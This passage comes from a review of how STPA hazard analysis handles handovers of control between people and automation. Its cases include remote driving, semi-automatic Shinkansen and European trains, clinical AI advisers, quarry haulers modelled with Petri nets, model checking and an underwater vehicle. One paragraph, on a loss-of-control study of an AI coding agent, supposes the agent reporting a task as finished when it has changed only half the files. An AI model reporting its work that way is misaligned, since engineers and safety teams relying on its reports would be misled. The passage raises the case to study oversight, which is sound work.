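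They identify remote driving as an important source of unsafe control actions, but do not analyze the remote driver's errors or their possible causes. They regard the safety of remote driving as a special problem and concentrate on conditions around the vehicle, such as those that could mislead its sensors. Their study therefore shows that the remote driver belongs in the analysis, but provides little information about how a takeover could go wrong.

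In an invented example of what such an analysis might find, the software stops the vehicle because it has detected a pedestrian behind a parked van. The remote driver's video doesn't show the pedestrian, so the vehicle seems stuck for no reason. The remote driver takes over and moves it forward, endangering the pedestrian even though the cameras, the radio link and the software have all worked.

One remedy is for the software to report to the remote driver why it stopped. Another is for the software to remain able to brake after the remote driver takes over. The driver and the software would then both be responsible for avoiding pedestrians, and the software's brake command would have to take priority.

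Graubohm and colleagues say in the text that the vehicle is in "autonomous mode", and their control structure includes both the software and the remote driver. An analyst would need a separate diagram to show when one takes over from the other.

### Which duties move on the Tokaido Shinkansen

Suzuki (2025), in the MIT master's thesis *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation*, applied STPA to the operator's plan to introduce semi-automatic trains on Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen from around 2028. The trains will run at Grade of Automation 2 (GoA2), in which software controls the speed and a driver stays in the cab. The high-speed railway, which runs between Tokyo and Osaka, carried about 432,000 passengers a day in the 2023 fiscal year.

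The trains already have a protection system that brakes if they approach the speed limit. The new driving software will work within that limit.

| Duty | Current trains | Semi-automatic trains |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if the train approaches the speed limit | Protection system | Protection system |
| Adjust the speed to keep to the timetable | Driver | Driving software |
| Stop at the right place on the platform | Driver | Driving software |
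| Open and close the train doors | Conductor | Driver |
| Respond to emergencies from the cab | Driver | Driver |

The change in the fourth row is easy to miss in a project about automation because the duty passes from one human to another. It also reduces the number of people involved in operating doors and checking safety at a station from three to two. This matters because the line's only recorded fatal accident involved a passenger caught in a train door at departure.

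Suzuki examined 20 control actions, identified 59 ways they could be unsafe, and worked out 11 scenarios in detail. In most of these scenarios, nothing has broken. Four examples follow, each with one of Suzuki's proposed design changes.

| Scenario | Possible design change |
|---|---|
| The control center tells the driver by radio to slow down. A speed limit for a different section then appears on the screen. The driver thinks it replaces the spoken order and stops slowing the train by hand. | The control center follows each spoken order with a signal that the protection system can enforce |
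| The driver hears of a temporary limit of 220 km/h but leaves the software on, because the train is going more slowly than that. The software then updates its target speed and accelerates past the limit. | The driver can enter a temporary limit into the train's systems |
| A sensor detects a child between the platform doors and the train. The platform attendant can't see anyone, ignores the alert and lets the train leave. | The attendant must clear the alert before giving permission to depart |
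| After an attack on board, the driver leaves the software on to reach the next station. The train isn't scheduled to stop there and passes through before the control center can arrange it. | A button requests an emergency stop at the station and switches the software off |

In the first two scenarios, the driver knows about a speed limit that the software hasn't received. Until the control center sends a signal, only the driver can enforce the limit, even though the software controls the speed. An allocation table would need a separate entry for "obey spoken speed limits", because "control the speed" would suggest that the software handles them.

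A fifth scenario involves reporting brake deterioration, a driver's duty that may never have been written down. Drivers who needed stronger braking than usual at several stations would suspect that the brakes were deteriorating and report it. The new software can compensate for gradual wear by braking harder, without alerting anyone, until the brakes can no longer stop the train at the right place. Suzuki proposes comparing the software's predicted braking level with the level it actually uses, and alerting maintenance staff if the difference persists.

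The driving software has one mode for running between stations and another, station-stop mode, for the final approach to a platform. Between stations, the software switches off if the driver applies the brakes. In station-stop mode it stays on, and the train uses the stronger of the driver's and the software's braking commands. Braking therefore gives the driver full control only between stations.

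Suzuki describes how a software error could mix up these two rules. After a station stop, station-stop mode ends, but the setting that keeps the driver from switching it off remains active. The train leaves, and the driver brakes lightly to take over, but the software stays on. When the driver releases the brakes to let the train coast, it accelerates. Suzuki's remedies include a check for leftover settings and a rule that any manual command switches off the mode used between stations.

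Suzuki describes these modes in words. The thesis has control structures for the whole railway, for departure, and for running and stopping, but they are divided by phase rather than by mode. A state-transition diagram would have made the braking rule explicit, because it needs an entry for "driver brakes" in each mode. It would not have predicted the leftover setting, but testers could use the entries as a checklist and try the brakes in both modes, including just after a station stop.

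Suzuki built the design from public information and some assumptions, so the real trains may differ. Suzuki argues that traditional methods could overlook many of these scenarios because they start from failures. This is plausible for the spoken speed limits, which involve no failure, but Suzuki did not apply a traditional method to the same design for comparison.

### Semi-automatic trains in Europe

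*Towards applying STPA to autonomous railway systems* (Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi, 2025) covers the same grade of automation on European main lines. The software takes over acceleration and braking and coordinates them with the timetable, while the driver supervises. A separate protection system enforces safe speeds and distances. The researchers drew up a control structure from European regulations, technical specifications and research projects, then refined it using published studies.

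The study stops before the third step of STPA, so it doesn't identify specific hazards or propose design changes. It mentions mode confusion as one problem a later analysis could find. It discusses changes between grades of automation only in words and leaves them to future work.

In their control structure, drivers either watch for signals beside the track or read them on a display in the cab, depending on the version of the protection system. European trains can cross from one country's network to another, so a driver might have to change where to look during a journey while the train stays at GoA2. An analyst should check whether the driver's responsibilities change at that point, because the grade of automation would not show it.

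Suzuki found a related gap in the international standards for automated urban railways, which engineers can also consult for high-speed trains. These standards don't clearly define how authority passes when a driver uses the emergency brake, so each project has to make its own rules.

### When an AI assistant becomes the controller

A train driver can usually tell which system is applying the brakes, but it can be harder to say who is in control when software only gives advice. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, software that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

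They found that an AI assistant's place in the control structure varies. It can be a controlled process when people use it to support their own decisions, but it is in effect a controller when their organization requires them to follow its output. The software's role is clearer in the insulin system, because it adjusts doses without a human approving each one.

The sepsis system estimates a baby's risk so that doctors can order tests early. The doctors officially make the final decisions, but Rismani and colleagues point out that the software constrains those decisions if a hospital requires doctors to use it. How much it constrains them depends on what the hospital requires.

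| Hospital rule | Who decides whether to test after an alert | Role of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors may consult the system | Doctor | Adviser |
| Doctors must read every alert | Doctor | Adviser, with a guaranteed hearing |
| Doctors must order tests after every alert | Software, in effect | Controller |

The software's code could be identical under all three of these illustrative rules, but the third creates a new operating mode because it passes responsibility for deciding whether to test to the software. A management decision causes this change, so an analyst who studies only the software and its users could miss it.

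The second and third rules also differ when an alarm is false. A doctor who examines the baby and finds another explanation can decline the test under the second rule but not under the third. The hospital could restore that safeguard by letting doctors decline a test if they record a reason, but the rule would then need to give them enough time to examine the baby first.

Rismani and colleagues drew nine control diagrams, three for each system, to cover different parts of its development and use. They explain the assistant's changing role in words rather than drawing a diagram for each operating mode. In their guidelines, they advise analysts to treat control relationships as dependent on context. A state-transition diagram would add the event that changes the context, such as the date the hospital's rule takes effect.

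### A controller that is also a controlled process

An AI system can be a controller and a controlled process at the same time. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, model a company whose software engineers use an AI coding agent. The three controllers in their control structure are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The engineer and the agent are also controlled processes, because other controllers direct them. The main controlled process is the company's code.

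Each controller therefore needs a different process model. The agent's model must include the state of the code and what the engineer has asked for. The engineer's must include what the agent is doing as well as what the code does, and the safety team's must include both the agent and the engineer. If the agent reports that it has finished a task when it has changed only half the files, the engineer's model of the code will be wrong, and the safety team's may be too.

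Here the human belongs above the automation for much of the work, since the engineer assigns a task and checks the result. But an engineer who edits a file while the agent is working on it shares control with the agent, like a driver holding the wheel while the software steers. Carlucci and colleagues use one control structure and no mode diagram. To analyze shared editing, an analyst could add separate modes for "agent edits", "engineer edits" and "both edit", and specify whose changes take priority when both edit.

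## How far the results can be trusted

An analyst who has drawn the mode diagram, filled in the allocation table and examined every mode change ends up with a set of constraints. Suppose engineers build a system that satisfies all of them. To conclude that its mode changes are safe, they would have to accept four premises:

1. The diagram shows every mode the system can be in.
2. The table lists every responsibility that somebody must meet to prevent the hazards.
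3. The analyst has found every way in which a mode change could be unsafe.
4. People notice, believe and do what the analysis assumes.

The argument fails if any of these is false, so each needs its own evidence.

### Modes that nobody drew

A state-transition diagram shows the whole system in one mode at a time. But in a system with several computers, each computer keeps its own record of the mode, and these records can differ.

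Baumgart and colleagues, from Mälardalen University, Volvo and the research institute RISE, looked for such disagreements when a quarry hauler passes between the central server and a worker's remote control. They used Petri nets, which are diagrams made of circles (places) and rectangles (transitions) connected by arrows. Each circle stands for a condition, such as "the hauler is in automatic mode", and each rectangle stands for an event. A token in a circle means that the condition holds. An event can happen only if the circles with arrows leading to it hold enough tokens. It removes those tokens and puts new ones in the circles its own arrows lead to. Several circles can hold tokens at once, so one net can show the hauler, the server and the remote control each in its own state. In a timed Petri net, events also take time, which helps in modeling slow messages.

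The researchers drew a small net for each machine, joined the nets, and adjusted the result until a normal handover worked. In one simulation, the net got stuck with tokens in both the hauler's automatic mode and its remote mode. A real hauler can't be in both, so they treated this as a clue and looked for a cause. They found that the worker might hand a hauler back to the server by mistake and immediately ask for it again. By then the server may already have told the hauler to switch to automatic mode, so the hauler receives conflicting requests and can end up in the wrong mode. The researchers could force this by delaying the messages.

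If each of the three machines has two possible states, there are 2³ = 8 combinations. The designers intend only the two in which all three machines record the same controller, either the server or the worker. In the other six, the machines' records don't match, and a handover passes through some of these combinations whenever messages take time to arrive. A diagram with two boxes, "automatic" and "remote", shows none of the six, but the analyst can list them and ask how long each could last and what the hauler would do in the meantime.

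### Did STPA miss them?

Baumgart and colleagues consider it "impossible" to find hazards like this one with STPA, because it covers one control action at a time. Their view is compatible with the claim in the *STPA Handbook* that its four types of unsafe control action are complete, because the two statements are about different things.

STPA's four types of unsafe control action cover the ways a single command can be unsafe, but they don't supply the contexts to check. The *STPA Handbook* allows a context to include a controller's state and previous actions, so an analyst could write "the server commands automatic mode when the worker has just asked for control again". That is an ordinary entry in an STPA table, so it is too strong to call finding this case with STPA "impossible". But the analyst has to think of the context first, and the simulation prompted this, while the control structure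 doesn't.

The study also tested STPA only lightly. The researchers found 15 unsafe control actions in what they call a first brainstorming, on a simplified case. Their published table covers two of the messages. It has no entry under timing for the command that releases a hauler from the fleet, yet the simulation exposed exactly this kind of problem, a badly timed command to switch modes. The same people did both analyses, so they were also examining the problem for a second time when they used the Petri nets.

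The researchers acknowledge that a Petri net is hard to defend as correct when its makers had to adjust it to get it working, and that nets for large systems become too complex to maintain easily. Simulation also shows only the behavior that occurs in the runs performed.

### Responsibilities missing from the table

STPA does not prove that a list of responsibilities is complete. The list depends on the control structure, so an analyst who leaves a part out of the diagram can miss a responsibility. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, study systems that change their own behavior while running. They warn that an analyst who applies STPA without knowing how to model such a system might produce an inadequate analysis. They offer a template containing the usual parts of such a system, including those that monitor it,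 plan changes and carry them out, so an analyst who starts from the template is less likely to forget one. They applied their method to three systems described in the literature, which shows that the template is usable but not how many omissions it prevents.

Another way to look for omissions is to compare STPA with a different method. Abrecht (2016), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis Applied to an Offshore Supply Vessel*, made this comparison for US Navy vessels with dynamic positioning, in which a computer controls the thrusters, engines and rudders. In one mode the computer makes the vessel follow another ship, and in another the crew steers with a joystick. An independent team had analyzed the vessels with fault trees. The vessels also had a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and what happens when it does.

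Abrecht reports that STPA recovered every component failure in these analyses and added many other problems. Three of them are relevant here.

| What STPA added | Why the other analyses did not show it |
|---|---|
| The crew forgets to change the alarm thresholds as the two ships move closer together | No component fails |
| The crew switches on automatic following when the sea is too rough for it | No component fails; the crew has little measured information about the sea |
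| One of three signal processing units fails in the middle of a maneuver, and the computer loses the thruster, engine and rudder connected to it | In trials the vessel was almost stationary, and the other two units compensated |

The first row is a responsibility that an allocation table could easily omit. Procedure requires the crew to adjust the thresholds, but the system works without the adjustment, so a missed one may go unnoticed. The fault-tree team estimated a 1.5% chance that the operator would fail to avert a collision in an emergency. Abrecht points out that the chance could be much higher if the alarm is still set for a wider gap between the ships. One remedy is for the software to adjust the thresholds itself.

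The second row concerns an unsafe mode change. Abrecht suggests giving the crew a measured classification of the sea state and, if possible, blocking the change to automatic following when wind or waves exceed the limits. The block would be a guard on that transition in a state-transition diagram.

The comparison is good evidence that an analyst using STPA on such a vessel can find what the older methods find. It is weaker evidence that STPA finds every hazard, because comparing two lists can't reveal a hazard missing from both. Abrecht worked under Leveson's supervision and concedes that a one-to-one comparison of the methods is difficult. The fault trees were meant to estimate how likely a failure of the positioning system was to cause a collision, and the trials were meant to certify the vessel for a class of positioning system that most ships use in other ways. Some of STPA's additional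 findings therefore lay outside the questions the other teams had set out to answer.

### Would another analyst find the same hazards?

If two competent analysts study the same handover and list different hazards, at least one list is incomplete. Several studies have tested how consistent and accurate analysts are, but not always in the way most relevant here.

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, checked whether people using STPA and two other methods got the same results on a second attempt, and how well their results matched a benchmark. People using STPA identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods, with no statistically significant differences between the methods.

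STPA did better in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme). Four analysts each applied a different method to the same hypothetical system, and STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm rate. But only one analyst used each method, so the result could reflect the analyst as much as the method.

The best response to these findings is to use more than one analyst. Dallat and Salmon tested a related method in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Individuals performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the individuals' results. Experts also judged that some of the "false alarms" might be credible risks, which suggests that the benchmark was incomplete.

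Suppose each analyst has a 50% chance of finding a particular hazard. If three analysts work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But if all three work from the same state-transition diagram and it omits a mode, they are likely to miss the same hazards. When analyzing mode changes, it would therefore make sense for each analyst to draw the diagram separately before they compare tables.

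Comparing two analysts' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many unsafe mode changes both missed. Suppose one analyst finds 30 and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The first found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If the first found the same share of all the unsafe changes, there are 30 / 0.75 = 40 in total. Together they found 36, so about four remain. This estimate is too low if some unsafe changes are hard for everyone to spot, which seems likely.

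To make this estimate, researchers need to know how closely independent analysts agree. None of the studies above measures this agreement for STPA, and three more recent works do not settle the question either.

Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, says that his more formal way of building loss scenarios makes the results more consistent and less dependent on who does the analysis, but he gives no figures for agreement between analysts. He lists 14 example applications and says that in every one the process found critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. That is encouraging for the new process, but if a more careful search always finds something critical, a completed hazard analysis is weak grounds for thinking that nothing critical remains.

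The second work, *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026), reports an audit of a government-funded effort to apply STPA to an important information system. The audit used an SAE standard that lets a client require compliant STPA in a contract. Of 70 items, 57 scored zero ("not addressed"), ten scored one, one scored two, none scored the full three, and two did not apply. The team was talented and used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the required activities. It had no experienced facilitator, no formal training and no plan for the analysis. In fairness to the team, the project had been running for several years, and the standard was not published until March 2025.

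Thomas and Young use the audit to answer the complaint that "STPA doesn't work". Their answer is reasonable in this case, but it would be too easy to blame every disappointing result on poor execution. A fairer test would first score how well each analysis was executed, then check whether the well-executed ones found more of the hazards that later appeared.

Language models can now produce these analyses too, which makes them easier to repeat. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The tool guarantees that no slot is empty, but it can't create a slot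 for a controller or command that is missing from the control structure.

Their work also shows how hard agreement is to measure. An early version of the tool compared items by their identifiers and reported 100% disagreement when two models used different names for the same controllers. The current version compares words. For two entries with word sets *A* and *B*, leaving out common words such as "the", the similarity is

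|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

and a score above 0.4 can count as a match. "Operator switches to manual too late" and "pilot switches to manual too late" share three of five distinct words, so they score 0.6 and match. "Pilot takes the joystick too late" shares only "late" with the first entry. It scores 1/7, or about 0.14, although in the fish-farm example it means the same thing. When Tetteh and colleagues compared meanings with a language-processing model instead, measured agreement on losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. Any future figure for agreement between human analysts will need a clear rule for what counts as the same hazard.

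### Having a computer check the modes

A computer can do part of the search for unsafe changes. An engineer first turns the mode diagram into a model, with the current mode as a variable, the events as inputs, and the transition rule as instructions for choosing the next mode. Other relevant facts, such as whether the sonar works, become further variables. A program called a model checker then explores every state the model can reach and tests whether any sequence of events breaks a given rule. If one does, the program prints that sequence. For the underwater vehicle at the fish farm, four modes and three yes-or-no facts would give at most 4 × 2³ = 32 states, but models of real software are usually far larger.

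Engineers often write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step", X means "at the next step" and F means "at some step from now on". In *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) derived such rules from STPA, used a model checker to test a state model against them, and generated software tests from the model. They demonstrated this on cruise-control software for a Lego robot.

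Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, go further and generate the state machine itself. The analyst first lists the variables in the controller's process model. For each combination of values considered, called a context, the analyst decides whether giving, withholding or mistiming a command would be hazardous. A program then translates these decisions into rules. In the table, *c* means the context holds and *a* means the controller is sending the command. The table omits the parts of the rules that apply only to the first step.

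| Type | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Given | G(*c* → ¬*a*) | Never send the command in this context |
| Not given | G((¬*c* ∧ X *c*) → X((*a* R *c*) ∧ F *a*)) | Each time the context begins, send the command at least once before it ends |
| Too late | G(¬*c* → X(*c* → *a*)) | Send the command as soon as the context begins |
| Too early | G((¬*c* ∧ X *c*) → ¬*a*) | Do not send the command in the step before the context begins |
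| Applied too long | G((*c* ∧ *a*) → X(¬*c* → ¬*a*)) | Stop sending the command when the context ends |
| Stopped too soon | G((*c* ∧ *a*) → X(¬*a* → ¬*c*)) | Keep sending the command while the context lasts |

The expression *a* R *c* in the second row means that the context must last until the controller has sent the command. Petzold and von Hanxleden wrote new rules for several types because they found that earlier translations also forbade some safe behavior.

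The generated machine starts with one state for each command and one state in which the controller sends nothing. A "not given" rule then adds arrows into the command's state whenever the context holds, and a "given" rule adds an arrow out of it. The two duration rules may split a state in two to record whether the context held when the machine sent the command.

Petzold and von Hanxleden prove that the resulting machine obeys all the rules except possibly those of the "too early" type. Those rules depend on the context one step later, which the software can't determine in advance. Petzold and von Hanxleden also add rules for desired commands, because safety rules alone don't ensure that the machine does its job.

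Applied to adaptive cruise control, the method produced a state machine with four states: no command, stop, accelerate and decelerate. An earlier model of the same system, built by hand, also showed whether cruise control was on or off. The generated model did not, because the analyst's process model had no variable for it. The proof was sound despite the missing mode. Model checking is therefore a good safeguard against overlooking an unsafe sequence of known events, but it offers little help with modes that nobody has listed.

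### A rule for the underwater vehicle

In the fish-farm example, the refined design requires the software to keep the vehicle off the net in fallback until the operator has confirmed taking over. The matching unsafe control action is "the controller gives up keeping the vehicle off the net when the vehicle is in fallback and the operator has not confirmed". This is of the "given" type, so the rule is

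G((*fallback* ∧ ¬*confirmed*) → ¬*release*)

Here *release* is true when the software is no longer keeping the vehicle off the net.

The original design breaks this rule after three events. Starting in manual, the operator selects position holding, then selects net following, and then the position estimate fails. The vehicle enters fallback and the software stops keeping it off the net, although nobody has confirmed anything. A model checker would print this sequence of events. Comparing the columns of the allocation table revealed the same gap, but a model checker can repeat its search in moments whenever the designers change the design.

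A design can also obey the rule and still be dangerous. Suppose *confirmed* becomes true the first time the operator takes over and the software never resets it. The next time the vehicle enters fallback, the rule allows the software to give up control immediately. This resembles the leftover setting that Suzuki described on the Shinkansen. The designers have to think of adding a second rule that makes *confirmed* false whenever a new fallback begins.

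### What no such check can show about a person

In the model, *confirmed* means that the operator has pressed a button. The model can't show whether the operator has looked at the sonar, understood it, or pressed the button only to silence the alarm.

One of the two main ways to model the operator is to let the simulated operator do anything at any time. If the rule still holds, the software will keep the vehicle off the net until it receives a confirmation, whatever else the operator presses. This is a strong result about the software, but it can't show that the vehicle stays clear after the handover, because the simulated operator is also free to steer into the net.

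The other way is to assume that the operator steers away within, say, five seconds. The model checker might then prove that the vehicle never touches the net, but only for operators who react that fast. Engineers have to get the reaction time from experiments with people, because the proof assumes it.

This objection is weaker against STPA than it may seem, because STPA considers the worst case and covers human control actions too. The difficulty returns at the end, when the analyst turns a human error into a constraint such as "the operator must check the distance before accepting control", because writing the constraint down doesn't ensure that the operator will follow it. Where possible, it is safer to put the constraint on the machine, as Abrecht did with the alarm thresholds, although any new automatic function then needs its own analysis.

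*Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis* (2020) applies concurrent task analysis to a remotely operated underwater vehicle that can inspect subsea installations partly by itself while a human monitors it. The method models the operator's and the system's tasks together, including how they interact, and can represent changes in the level of autonomy during an operation. It is success-oriented, meaning it describes what must go right, whereas STPA looks for what could go wrong.

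For the handover at the fish farm, such an analysis might line up the tasks like this:

| Software's task | Operator's task |
|---|---|
| Detect that the position estimate has failed | Watch the video for holes |
| Sound the alarm and show the distance to the net | Stop the inspection and read the distance |
| Keep the vehicle off the net | Decide which way to steer |
| Transfer control | Hold down the button, then steer |

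The table shows that the operator needs the distance before deciding where to steer, so a display that appeared only after the transfer would come too late. An allocation table shows who is responsible for staying clear of the net, but not the order in which the operator does these steps. The task analysis can also serve as a draft of the operating procedure, a use that *Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis* proposes. Its weakness is that it only describes an operator who does each task correctly and does nothing else. An analyst could use it to identify the operator's tasks, then apply STPA's four types of unsafe control action to each step.

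Neither method replaces observing the system in use. *A systems approach to hazard identification* (2024) extends STPA to a solar-powered, wave-propelled uncrewed surface vehicle. The analysis covers safety, security, changes in the level of autonomy, and the vehicle's interactions with its energy sources. The researchers then compared the results with operational experience from several field campaigns.

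Comparing the analysis with events at sea is a better test than comparing two analyses done on paper, because those events can reveal hazards that neither analyst imagined. However, the test covers only one fairly simple vehicle, and a few campaigns are unlikely to include the rarest combinations of events. If a predicted hazard never occurred, it may be a false alarm, or the vehicle may not have been at sea for long enough. Problems that occurred at sea but were missing from the analysis are more informative, because each shows that a mode, a responsibility, an unsafe change or an assumption about people was wrong or missing.
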